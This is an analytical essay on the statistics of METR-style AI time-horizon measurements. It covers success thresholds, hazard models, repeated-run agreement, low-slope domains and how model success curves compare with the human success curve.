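In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon was at the limit of what the suite could measure. Some commentators took this to mean that the model had become too capable for the tests. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that "50% is a low bar". He added that there was still plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success, and that nobody had data at 95% or 99%. Kwa, writing for METR, had already argued that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot.

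The logistic formula gives a 99% horizon for any model. For Opus 4.6 it is 19 seconds, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it is just under four minutes. That twelvefold difference comes entirely from the two fitted slopes. Since a shared-slope fit would put Opus 4.6 ahead, a buyer can't use these figures to judge which model is more dependable. Kwa and colleagues say their data can't support confident estimates even at 95%.

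According to Kwa, a real measurement at 99% would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A simple calculation gives the same number. A model that fails 1% of tasks has a 0.99^300, or 5%, chance of passing all of 300 independent tasks, so even a perfect score is only just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If each band covered a factor of four in length, the range from one second to 30 hours would need about 2,500 tasks, while TH1.1 has 228 in total.

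Running the same tasks more often doesn't solve the problem, because a model usually passes all its runs on a task or fails them all. Adding near-copies of existing tasks doesn't help either. The suite has to include the unusual tasks that the model would fail in real use, and at a 1% failure rate there may be few of them.

The tasks must also be almost free of faults. Suppose one task in fifty is impossible, perhaps because its scoring program rejects correct answers. A model that passes every sound task then scores 98%, however short the tasks are. No task length gives a 99% success rate, so every model's 99% horizon is zero. At lower thresholds, the same faults distort the horizon less. The table assumes a slope of 0.87 on the sound tasks and a curve that follows the observed success rates.

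| Threshold | Success needed on sound tasks | Effect on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.0% | 5% shorter |
| 80% | 81.6% | 11% shorter |
| 90% | 91.8% | 23% shorter |
| 95% | 96.9% | 44% shorter |
| 99% | 101.0% | no horizon |

Even if faults affected only one task in 200, they would still make the 99% horizon 55% shorter, which is why Kwa asks for an error rate far below 1%. A logistic fit would hide the problem because its curve can't level off at 98%. The curve would become flatter instead and still give a 99% horizon, though a very short one.

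### Measuring a second threshold

Marcus's point about headroom is more useful at 80%. Even the strongest models' 80% horizons are well inside the range of METR's task lengths. Measuring an 80% horizon separately from the 50% horizon requires enough tasks close to that length and a success curve whose top can move independently of its bottom.

The number of tasks needed is manageable. With 25 tasks close to the 80% horizon, the success rate has a standard error of eight percentage points. At a slope of 0.87, this makes the 95% interval for the horizon a factor of about three in each direction. A hundred tasks would narrow it to a factor of 1.8. (Both figures count each task once, however many runs it has.)

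Kwa recommends fitting a monotone spline on the log-odds scale when the benchmark is large enough. Barry fitted a local regression to the Opus 4.6 results, which estimates success at each length from the nearest half of the tasks and gives the closest ones the most weight. After correction for noise in the human times, this fit gave an 80% horizon of 83 minutes, while four less flexible fits gave 74 to 90. It gave no corrected 50% horizon because some of the curves in the noise simulations never fell to 50%. Without the public tasks, its 80% horizon was 67 minutes, and the other four ranged from 61 to 71. An 80% horizon of 1 to 1.5 hours therefore doesn't depend on the logistic curve, though all five fits use the same tasks and the same rough noise correction.

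The fit that predicts best may not measure each model's 80% horizon separately from its 50% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's spline fit derives both from a single ability score for each model. It can give a better estimate of the 80% horizon than METR's fit, but it can't show that a model is unusually dependable on short tasks for its 50% horizon.

Someone comparing two models can check each model's published 80% horizon without fitting a curve. They can average the model's success rates on tasks half to twice as long as that horizon and count the task families those tasks come from. If the average is far from 80% across a few dozen families, the fitted curve is probably wrong in that range, and the observed success rates are a better guide to the model's performance there.

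## Deciding whether a slope shows how reliable a model is

A model with a flat success curve fails some short tasks as well as many long ones, but it isn't necessarily unreliable. An 80% success rate on half-hour tasks, for example, could mean that the model has a one-in-five chance of failing any such task, or that it always solves four-fifths of them and never solves the rest.

Suppose two models both have a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1. The first is erratic and has the same chance of success on every task of a given length. The second is patchy and passes either all its runs on a task or none.

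| Human time | Success rate (both models) | Two runs both succeed: erratic | Two runs both succeed: patchy | At least one success in four runs: erratic | At least one success in four runs: patchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 80% | 64% | 80% | 99.8% | 80% |
| 2 h | 50% | 25% | 50% | 94% | 50% |
| 8 h | 20% | 4% | 20% | 59% | 20% |

METR's fit depends only on the share of runs passed at each length, so it gives both models the same horizon and slope. But if the patchy model fails an eight-hour task, running it again wastes money, whereas four attempts by the erratic model will usually include a success. For a job that recurs every day, the patchy model is better, because once it succeeds, it will keep succeeding.

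Real models lie between the two. METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Six independent runs with a 50% chance of success each would all have the same result only 3% of the time. If we take METR's thirds at face value and assume that the mixed tasks average 50%, a second run on the same task succeeds about 83% of the time after a success and 17% of the time after a failure.

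Runs also agree more often than chance would predict in the data as a whole. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets are unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. The expected figure is already high because runs on very short or very long tasks mostly agree. Tasks of the same length therefore differ a great deal in how hard they are for a given model. Before this evidence entered the discussion, though, several analysts interpreted the shape of the success curve as showing how failures happen during a task.

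### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task, given that it has succeeded so far. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. The minutes are human time, so a model that works four times faster than a person still faces an hour's worth of hazard on a one-hour task. With a constant hazard, success decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

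p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The reasoning is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task. A model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

A curve in which success falls exponentially with task length has no slope parameter. For every model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. Two models' curves could never cross, so one number would be enough to compare them at every success rate.

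When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. Ord also drew exponential curves over METR's plots for six models and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic curves, with one fewer parameter, but called for a formal comparison.

Later measurements don't favour the simplest version of this idea, in which all tasks share a constant hazard. That would make every model's 50% horizon 3.1 times its 80% horizon, but the ratios on TH1.1 run from about 4 to 10, so success falls more gradually with task length than it does on Ord's curve.

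### A hazard that seems to fall

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It lets the hazard change over time:

p(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ is the shape. When κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rises when κ is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls when κ is below 1, so that anything that survives the early period is likely to last.

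Every model had a shape below 1. The leading models had shapes between about 0.6 and 0.9, and the people in METR's data had a shape of about 0.37. Hamilton took this to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while models keep making random errors. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but their shapes showed no clear trend. On this reading, progress had made errors rarer without making models better at recovering from them as a task went on.

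Hamilton was cautious about the evidence for the Weibull curve. On a standard measure of fit, the Weibull did better for seven models and the logistic for seven, and a joint analysis of all the models slightly favoured the logistic.

By February, the result had nevertheless led Ord to drop the constant-hazard assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, mainly because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1. Ord also pointed out that, for a given 50% horizon, a lower shape parameter is neither better nor worse, since it means more success on long tasks and less on short ones.

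Claude Opus 4.5 didn't fit the new picture. It had a very long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon, so Ord expected it to have an unusually low shape value, like a person's. Ord was puzzled to find that the value was similar to other models'. The gap between the two horizons may have been partly an artefact, since Zhao's fit on TH1.0 gives Opus 4.5 a much steeper curve than METR's fit does.

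### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

Neither Hamilton nor Ord had data on how a model's hazard changes during a task. METR's curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones. Zhao objected in November 2026 that such a comparison can't separate a change in hazard during a task from differences between tasks.

Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are hard for a model and half are easy. The model has a constant hazard on each kind, with a half-life of 30 minutes on the hard tasks and eight hours on the easy ones. The last column shows a single constant hazard that matches the average at 30 minutes.

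| Human time | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average | Single constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 50% | 96% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 h | 25% | 92% | 58% | 53% |
| 2 h | 6% | 84% | 45% | 28% |
| 4 h | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 8% |
| 8 h | almost 0% | 50% | 25% | 0.6% |

The average falls much more slowly than a single constant hazard predicts, because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy kind, which has a low hazard throughout. Each task's hazard is constant, but an analyst who sees only the averages would conclude that it drops from about 0.63 per hour over the first half-hour to 0.09 per hour between four and eight hours.

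Demographers have known about this effect since the 1970s. The frailest members of a population die first, so the death rate of the survivors can fall even while each person's risk is rising. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, writing that a mix of easier and harder tasks would make the overall hazard seem to decline.

Zhao proved that any logistic success curve with a slope of 1 or less can come from tasks that all have constant hazards, if the hazards differ between tasks in the right way. In a more general version, each task has a Weibull hazard with the same shape k, multiplied by its own difficulty factor. The success curve then establishes only that k is at least the slope, β. For example, a slope of 0.6 is compatible with a falling hazard (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) and a rising one (k = 2).

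The same limit applies to Hamilton's curve. A fitted shape of 0.6 shows that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6, and it could be well above 1. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and widely varying difficulty, the Weibull fit returned a shape of 0.53, even though the true shape within every task was 1.

This test can be applied using a model's published 50% and 80% horizons. If the 50% horizon is at least four times the 80% horizon, the slope is 1 or less, and a constant or rising hazard remains possible. If the ratio is below four, the slope is above 1, and only a rising hazard is possible under Zhao's assumptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratio is 3.9, which implies a rising hazard, but an error of only a few per cent in the ratio could change that result.

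### What repeated runs add

Running the same task twice provides information that the success curve lacks. Under a constant hazard, passing a one-hour task twice carries the same total risk as passing one two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard rises during a task, the two-hour task is riskier than two one-hour runs, and if the hazard falls, it is safer. Zhao turned this into a formula for the chance that two runs on a task of length t both succeed:

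p₂(t) = p(2^(1/k) · t)

The two-run success rate at a given task length equals the single-run rate at 2^(1/k) times that length. This multiplier is 2 if the hazard is constant, more than 2 if it falls and less than 2 if it rises. The patchy model's runs always agree, so its multiplier is 1 and its two-run and single-run curves are the same.

To estimate 1/k, Zhao first fits the usual logistic curve to single runs. Zhao then takes every pair of runs on each task and finds the share in which both succeeded. A task with four passes in six runs has 15 pairs, and both runs passed in six of them, so its share is 40%. Finally, Zhao shifts the fitted curve towards shorter tasks, without changing its slope, until it matches these shares overall. The distance it moves gives 1/k.

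For GPT-5 on TH1.0, the estimate is 0.27 when all pairs of runs count. This gives a two-run horizon of 100 minutes, compared with 121 minutes for a single run in the same fit. Under a constant hazard, the two-run horizon would be about 60 minutes.

Zhao did this for 33 models in TH1.0 and 20 in TH1.1, and found no model whose 95% interval for 1/k was entirely above 1. So the data show no clear sign of a falling hazard in any model, though one could still exist. Among the strongest models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes), many had intervals entirely below 1, which is evidence against a constant or falling hazard. The table shows how many of these models had such an interval under different choices of data.

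| Data used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches of runs | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All tasks weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The last row gives the most reason to doubt that hazards rise. Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the estimates also moved. When Zhao kept only tasks with measured times, the median 1/k across all 20 models in TH1.1 rose from 0.66 to 0.78. This could be due to the mix of tasks or to errors in the human times, but Zhao couldn't establish either.

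### The assumptions behind the estimate

Zhao's method requires a model's runs on a task to be independent once we know how hard that task is for it. Runs launched together may share a software fault or a busy server, and a model with little randomness in its output may repeat itself. Either would make runs agree more, and someone using the method would mistake the extra agreement for a rising hazard.

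Pairs from different batches avoid part of this problem. Zhao grouped runs into batches by start time, with a gap of at least an hour between batches, and found no sign that runs in the same batch agreed more than runs in different ones. But the test was weak. In simulations, it detected a moderate extra correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time, and it can't detect anything that affects all batches alike.

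The method also assumes that the spread of difficulty among tasks doesn't change with their length. Nguyen and Fithian's item-response fit allows the spread to change, and there is reason to expect that it does in a suite that combines one-second tasks with research problems. The method also requires a logistic success curve, so the flat stretch they found between 2 and 30 minutes could distort the result. Leaving out tasks under eight minutes made little difference, but this removes only part of the flat stretch. Without the logistic curve, the analysis gave intervals too wide to be informative.

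Errors in human times are less of a problem for this conclusion, because random scatter around the true times raises 1/k. Correcting for it would strengthen the case for a rising hazard.

The most important assumption is that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. We need it to read k as a change during a task, but METR's data can't confirm it because METR never tests a task at two lengths. Without this assumption, a k above 1 may only mean that difficulty for the model grows faster than human time. A model's errors might accumulate during a long run, or a two-hour task might require an idea that the model either has or lacks. Each of these would make the model's runs agree in the way Zhao observed.

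### Four successes in a row

Zhao also reports a related result from Merlet Echavarría's *The reliability gap* (2026), which estimates the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of passing four runs out of four. Averaged over models, this four-run horizon is 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary one in TH1.0 and 2.39 times shorter in TH1.1. At those ratios, a model with a two-hour horizon would have a four-run horizon of about 50 minutes.

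For a patchy model, the two horizons would be equal. An erratic model with the average slope of 0.87 would need an 84% success rate on each run to pass all four half the time, so its four-run horizon would be about 6.8 times shorter than its single-run horizon. The observed ratio is roughly midway between 1 and 6.8 on a log scale. In Zhao's framework, it corresponds to a 1/k of about 0.61 to 0.63, while a constant hazard would give a ratio of 4.

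Merlet Echavarría treats the ratio as a gap in reliability and doesn't try to explain how failures happen during a task. That interpretation is enough for many purposes. A company that wants a model to do the same job repeatedly needs to know how often the model will succeed again, and the four-run horizon measures that directly.

### Why the mechanism matters more at 99% than at 50%

As long as all models' success curves have the same shape, that shape doesn't affect how fast horizons grow, but it greatly affects how long the 99% horizon is. Zhao cites Mahendrakar's *Three hazards under one horizon* (2026), which argues that the trend in 50% horizons barely depends on which account of failure is right, but every forecast of high reliability depends on it.

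The table uses a model with a two-hour horizon as an example. The last column is based on the assumptions that horizons double every 131 days, the TH1.1 rate since 2023, and that the shape of the curve never changes.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Time until the 99% horizon reaches two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 39 min | 104 sec | 2.2 years |
| Logistic, slope 0.87 | 24 min | 37 sec | 2.7 years |
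| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 18 min | 6 sec | 3.7 years |

The 80% horizons differ by about a factor of two and the 99% horizons by a factor of 17. The size of the gap depends on the fitted parameters, and Ord gives a 20-fold difference between the Weibull and logistic curves alone. Hamilton estimated that telling these two curves apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 tasks.

Mahendrakar argues that three accounts can be compatible because they describe different levels of the same data. These are the constant-hazard account, the logistic curve, and an account in which each step is less reliable than the last. For example, a model's steps could get less reliable as it works through a task while the average over many different tasks still looks logistic. Mahendrakar recommends publishing how success rates are spread across tasks, which requires repeated attempts at each one.

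### What a user can infer from a slope

The horizon and the slope are enough to estimate how many tasks of each length a model will complete when someone gives it many different tasks and runs each one once. The erratic and patchy models would complete the same number on average. This holds only for tasks like those in the suite, and to the extent that the fitted curve is accurate.

The slope can't show whether a retry is worthwhile, whether today's success will repeat tomorrow, or whether splitting a long run into stages, each with a fresh start, would help. Two models with equal slopes may differ in all these respects. A fresh start helps if mistakes accumulate during a run, but helps much less if the model lacks the knowledge to finish the task.

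A small test can answer the first two questions. A user could choose a few dozen tasks near the length that matters, run each four times, and compare the share of double successes with the overall success rate S. The number to calculate is

(share of double successes − S²) / (S − S²)

The value is about 0 for an erratic model and 1 for a patchy one. For GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, METR's rough split into thirds gives about 0.67. Retrying makes more sense when the value is low, provided the user can easily recognise a correct result. If the value is high, it is better to record which tasks the model can do and send the others elsewhere.

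### Testing one task at several lengths

To find out how the hazard changes during a task, researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths. Zhao suggests nested versions, in which a model attempts the first part of a task, then a longer part, then the whole, with several runs of each.

Suppose a two-hour task splits into two halves that each take people an hour. If the hazard is constant, a model's chance of completing the whole task is the square of its chance of completing the first half. If models complete the whole task more often than that, the hazard falls during the task, and if less often, it rises. Because the comparison is within each task, differences between tasks can't be mistaken for a change in hazard. It would still need many tasks, because the second half of any one task may be harder than the first. Each half would also need its own pass mark and human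 completion time.

Experimenters could also insert mistakes into the record of a run and see whether later steps get worse. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) did this with a controlled, many-turn task. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the number of turns grew, and accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the experimenters inserted more errors. Larger models were just as susceptible. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured step-by-step reliability in agents that make business decisions, and also found that the hazard rises as a run goes on.

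Both results are evidence against the idea that models become safer the longer they work. But METR's software tasks often let a model test its work and fix its mistakes, which could offset the accumulation of errors. Testing models on nested versions of those tasks, with and without inserted mistakes, would show whether this happens.

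## Judging a threshold where success barely depends on task length

A horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for models. On METR's software tasks they clearly are, but in some other kinds of work a model does almost as well on a day-long task as on a ten-minute one. Fitting a curve to results from such work still gives a 50% horizon, because even a nearly flat line crosses 50% somewhere. Small changes in the success rate then move that horizon a very long way.

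### How a low slope magnifies small differences

Suppose a model improves equally at every task length, so that its log-odds of success rise by Δ on all tasks. Its old curve was β(ln h − ln t), and the new one is β(ln h − ln t) + Δ. Setting the new curve to zero gives the new horizon h′:

ln(h′/h) = Δ/β

The same improvement moves the horizon further when the slope is lower. A rise from 50% to 60% success is a Δ of ln 1.5, or 0.405. The table shows how far this rise moves the horizon at METR's average slope, at a slope METR uses as a cut-off, and at the slope from a large survey of workplace tasks described below.

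| Slope per doubling of human time | β | Horizon after a rise from 50% to 51% | Horizon after a rise from 50% to 60% | Success on tasks 16 times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.87 | 5% longer | 1.6 times as long | 8% |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 12% longer | 3.1 times as long | 27% |
| 0.081 | 0.117 | 41% longer | 32 times as long | 42% |

Sampling error grows the same way. With n independent tasks near the 50% point, the log-odds have a standard error of about 2/√n, so ln h has a standard error of about 2/(β√n) even if we know β exactly. A benchmark with a slope of 0.25 per doubling would need about 6 times as many tasks to match the precision of one with METR's average slope, and a benchmark with a slope of 0.081 would need about 55 times as many.

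### METR's test of other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR tried to calculate horizons for nine existing benchmarks. The benchmarks covered science questions (GPQA Diamond), contest mathematics (MATH and Mock AIME), competitive programming (LiveCodeBench), software bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified), computer and website use (OSWorld and WebArena), simulated robot tasks (RLBench) and questions about videos (Video-MME). METR analyzed Tesla's self-driving software separately, using the distance between human interventions.

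METR fitted a slope for each model where results were available for individual tasks or for groups of easy and hard tasks. It excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half the models had slopes below 0.25 per doubling. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, compared with 1.82 at METR's average slope. The cut-off is a rule of thumb, but the table shows why one is needed.

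Success on video questions depends only weakly on video length. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths in the two groups are 1 and 45 minutes, the log-odds of success fall by about 0.14 each time video length doubles. METR's extrapolation puts the 50% point beyond 1,000 minutes, far outside the data.

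Video length is also a poor substitute for human time, since a person can skip through a video. METR therefore ran GPT-4o-mini on all 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, whose annotations give the length of the video segments needed to answer each question. Success fell by 0.9 percentage points per doubling of that length, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video. Price was no better as a measure of difficulty on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, where METR found no significant relationship between a job's price and how well OpenAI's o1 did on it.

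Length predicted success on LiveCodeBench and Mock AIME, with similar slopes for weak and strong models. On GPQA Diamond, the relationship looked strong for GPT-4 Turbo but weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most questions correctly. When a model has nearly solved a benchmark, its few remaining failures may come from causes unrelated to length, such as wrong answer keys, so a horizon can be meaningful for older models but not for the best ones.

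In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) fitted METR's curve to 50 computational mathematics problems, measuring human time by the five fastest solvers of each problem. The three strongest models had 50% horizons of 2.6 to 4.3 hours and 80% horizons of 1 to 1.35 hours. Any pairing of a 50% horizon with an 80% horizon from those ranges gives a slope β of at least 0.95, which is steeper than METR's average of 0.87. The 50% horizons are less certain than the 80% ones because only three or four problems took people longer than the 50% horizons.

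### What an assumed slope hides

Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, and one number can't determine both a horizon and a slope. For these benchmarks, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 per doubling and searched for the horizon at which the curve's average prediction matched the score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually gave horizons within 25% of those from the full method, which we'd expect because 0.6 is the average slope there.

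LiveCodeBench shows how assuming too shallow a slope can exaggerate the gap between models. METR put its easy problems at 8 minutes and its hard ones at 40, a fivefold difference, but said the difference would have to be about 40-fold for the slope to match that of METR's own tasks. This implies that LiveCodeBench's slope is roughly 1.4 per doubling of task length. Suppose all the problems took 20 minutes, and a weak model scored 20% and a strong one 80%. With a slope of 1.4, their horizons would be about 10 and 40 minutes. Assuming a slope of 0.6 would instead give 4 and 99 minutes, making a fourfold gap look 25-fold. METR saw this effect when it tried the shortcut on LiveCodeBench. OpenAI's o4-mini got a much longer horizon than its rivals, although the full method put it only somewhat ahead.

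If the true slope is lower than the assumed one, the shortcut should make gaps too small. METR reports the opposite for GPQA, where the shortcut gave faster growth, and attributes this to the low slopes of the best models. But by the formula, low slopes should lengthen those models' horizons in the full method and make growth faster under that method. METR dropped individual models with slopes below 0.25, which may explain the discrepancy because it would remove some of the longest horizons from the comparison.

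The same problem affects METR's finding that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. OSWorld had only overall scores, so METR had to assume its slope. Models are probably much worse at visual computer use, but the ratio is uncertain.

### A nearly flat curve across ordinary jobs

The largest study of task length outside software found a much lower slope than METR's. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks people do in each occupation. They kept the tasks that GPT-4 judged a language model could speed up by at least 10%, which excluded mostly physical work, and had GPT-5 write short, self-contained examples of each.

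The data cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings of answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five answers each, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 out of 9 meant that a manager would accept the answer as minimally sufficient without edits. The raters also reported how long the task would take a person, and the median task length was 2.75 hours.

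Models passed 60% of the time. Mertens and colleagues report a slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase in time, or 0.081 per doubling. On the fitted curve, success falls from 70% on five-minute tasks to 63% at one hour, 57% at eight hours and 54% at 24 hours.

Fitting METR's data in the same way gave a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase in task length, four times as steep as the workplace slope. This understates the difference, because 1.08 per tenfold increase is 0.33 per doubling, about half the average METR found by fitting each model separately. Pooling models with very different horizons presumably flattens the curve. Pooling matters little in the workplace data, where allowing for differences between models left the slope almost unchanged. The workplace slope is less than a seventh of the average from METR's separate fits.

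The kind of job doesn't explain the gap either. In an earlier analysis of about 17,000 ratings, computer and mathematical jobs had a slope of only 0.25 per tenfold increase in task length, or 0.075 per doubling. Of the 22 job families, only personal care and service, at 0.28 per doubling, slightly exceeded METR's cut-off of 0.25. METR's very short tasks aren't the cause, since leaving them out lowered METR's slope only to 0.99 per tenfold increase.

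A likelier reason is the form of the work. Each answer in the survey was a single text of at most 700 words, written from a prompt that contained all the information needed. In METR's tasks, a model has to take many actions that depend on earlier ones. Mertens and colleagues also suggest that the curve is steep where longer tasks contain longer chains of dependent steps. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) fits this explanation. It tested models as agents that produce finished work in office software, and their scores fell as human labour time rose.

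### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens and colleagues use the slope to distinguish two ways automation could arrive. With a steep curve, it arrives like a wave, reaching one task length after another. Workers see models fail at nearly all tasks of a certain length and, not long afterwards, succeed at nearly all of them. With a flat curve, automation arrives like a tide, and success rises at all lengths together.

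The next table compares the workplace curve with an invented curve that has METR's average slope and the same success rate at 2.75 hours. Both curves then shift up by 1 in log-odds.

| Human time | METR's slope: before | After | Workplace slope: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 97% | 99% | 70% | 86% |
| 1 h | 79% | 91% | 63% | 82% |
| 8 h | 38% | 62% | 57% | 78% |
| 24 h | 19% | 39% | 54% | 76% |
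| 100 h | 6% | 16% | 50% | 73% |

With METR's slope, the gain is large in the middle of the range and small at the ends, and the horizon goes from 4.5 hours to 14. With the workplace slope, the gain is 16 to 23 points everywhere, and the horizon goes from 100 hours to more than 500,000, or about 260 years of full-time work. A horizon that long is no use for judging what the model can do.

Doubling times are misleading for the same reason. For leading models, Mertens and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.41 in log-odds per year, enough to raise a 60% success rate to 69%. With the slope in their fit, that gain doubles the horizon every 2.7 months, but with METR's slope it would take 17 months. On METR's own tasks, the horizon doubled every 131 days (4.3 months), which at a slope of 0.6 is a gain of about 1.7 in log-odds per year. By this rough comparison, models improved four times as fast on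 METR's tasks, even though their horizon grew more slowly there. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

Even with METR's slope, success rates rise fairly slowly. For tasks of a given length, going from 10% to 90% success takes about seven doublings of the horizon. That would take 2.6 years at METR's pace and more than ten years at the workplace pace.

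### Whether wrong durations explain the flatness

Random error in task lengths flattens a success curve, and the survey's lengths are raters' estimates. Mertens and colleagues simulated this effect. They assumed a true slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase in task length, as in their fit to METR's data, then added random error to the reported lengths and refitted the curve. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the median error was a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large.

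The simulation treats the reported durations as exact, but they already contain the raters' errors, so the check is weaker than it looks. The earlier formula, fitted slope = true slope · V/(V + N), allows a rough correction. Four-fifths of the reported durations lie between half an hour and 25 hours, which puts their total variance, V + N, at about 2.3 in squared natural log units. For the fitted slope to be a quarter of the true slope, error has to make up three-quarters of that variance, which corresponds to a median error of only a factor of 2.4.

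Barry's figure implies that METR's researchers had a median error of about a factor of two when they estimated task lengths without timing anyone. If the survey's raters were equally accurate, the true slope would be about 0.51 per tenfold increase in task length, or 0.15 per doubling. That is nearly twice the published value but still below METR's cut-off, so estimation error may explain much of the flatness, though probably not all of it. Having several people estimate or, better, time the same tasks would show how large the error is.

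### When to report success rates instead

METR's cut-off, a slope of 0.25 per doubling of task length, is a reasonable place to stop reporting horizons. Below it, a success rate reported with the range of task lengths is more informative, and two models are easier to compare by their success on the same tasks. A horizon is also best left out if the interval for the slope includes zero or if the curve crosses 50% outside the tested lengths. In a new domain, checking how well human time predicts difficulty comes before reporting a horizon. Nguyen and Fithian recommend this check for any new benchmark of this kind.

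When the slope is low, the standard of quality can affect the horizon as much as ability does. If raters require "average" rather than "minimally sufficient" work, success on a task of median length in the survey falls from about 60% to 50%, and the horizon falls from about 100 hours to under three.

Horizons from domains with different slopes shouldn't be compared even when each is accurate. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks in two domains, one with METR's average slope and one with the workplace slope. Its horizons are 1.6 hours and 32 hours, which makes it look far more capable in the second domain, even though it fails 33% of five-minute tasks there and only 7% in the first.

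The same difficulty arises with data on real use. Anthropic (2026) estimated horizons from a million conversations on its Claude app and a million requests through its programming interface, mostly from businesses. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the data, it put the 50% point at 3.5 hours for the business requests and 19 hours for the app, compared with 2 hours on METR's tasks. Anthropic got the 19-hour figure by extending a shallow line. Claude estimated the human times and whether each task succeeded, and users chose the tasks and often corrected the model. The business figures are easier to interpret as success rates, which Anthropic puts at around 60% for tasks under an hour and roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more.

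## Comparing a model with people's own success curve

People also fail more often on longer tasks. In METR's data, their success rate falls to 50% at a task length under two hours, so a model can miss a fixed 50% or 80% bar on long tasks and still do better than the professionals METR hired. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, the LessWrong post discussed earlier, proposes using people's own success rates as the bar. It uses a logistic curve fitted to the human attempts and defines a model's human-relative horizon as the longest task length at which the model succeeds more often than people do, which is where the two success curves meet.

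### The human curve

METR fitted the human curve the same way as the models' curves. Its 50% horizon is 98 minutes, and its slope is about 0.385 per doubling of human time. This corresponds to a β of about 0.556, compared with an average of 0.87 for models on the same tasks. On the fitted curve, people succeed at 93% of one-minute tasks, 80% of eight-minute tasks and 22% of 16-hour tasks.

Ord noticed this flatness in METR's plot of the human results, where people still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. With a constant hazard and a half-life of an hour and a half, their success rate at that length would be 0.4%.

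### Where the curves meet

Let H stand for the human curve and M for the model's. The crossing formula for two models then gives the meeting point:

ln t = (β_H ln h_H − β_M ln h_M) / (β_H − β_M)

The post reports human-relative horizons for three models tested on TH1.0.

| Model | β | 50% horizon | Human-relative horizon | Success rate at that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 137 min | 269 min | 36% |
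| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.84 | 162 min | 440 min | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.58 | 289 min | 444 billion min | 0.0004% |

The figure for Opus 4.5 is about 3.7 million years of full-time work. Rearranging the formula shows where it comes from:

ln t = ln h_M + β_H · ln(h_M/h_H) / (β_M − β_H)

The last term divides by the difference between the slopes. If the model has the longer 50% horizon and its slope falls towards the human slope, that term grows without limit. For Opus 4.5, the slopes differ by only about 0.028.

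The next table keeps the human curve and the 289-minute horizon fixed and changes only the model's slope.

| Model's β | 80% horizon | Length at which the curves meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 53 min | 47 hours |
| 0.70 | 40 min | about 2 months of full-time work |
| 0.65 | 34 min | about 1.5 years |
| 0.60 | 29 min | about 2,000 years |
| 0.584 | 27 min | about 3.7 million years |
| 0.556 | 24 min | never |

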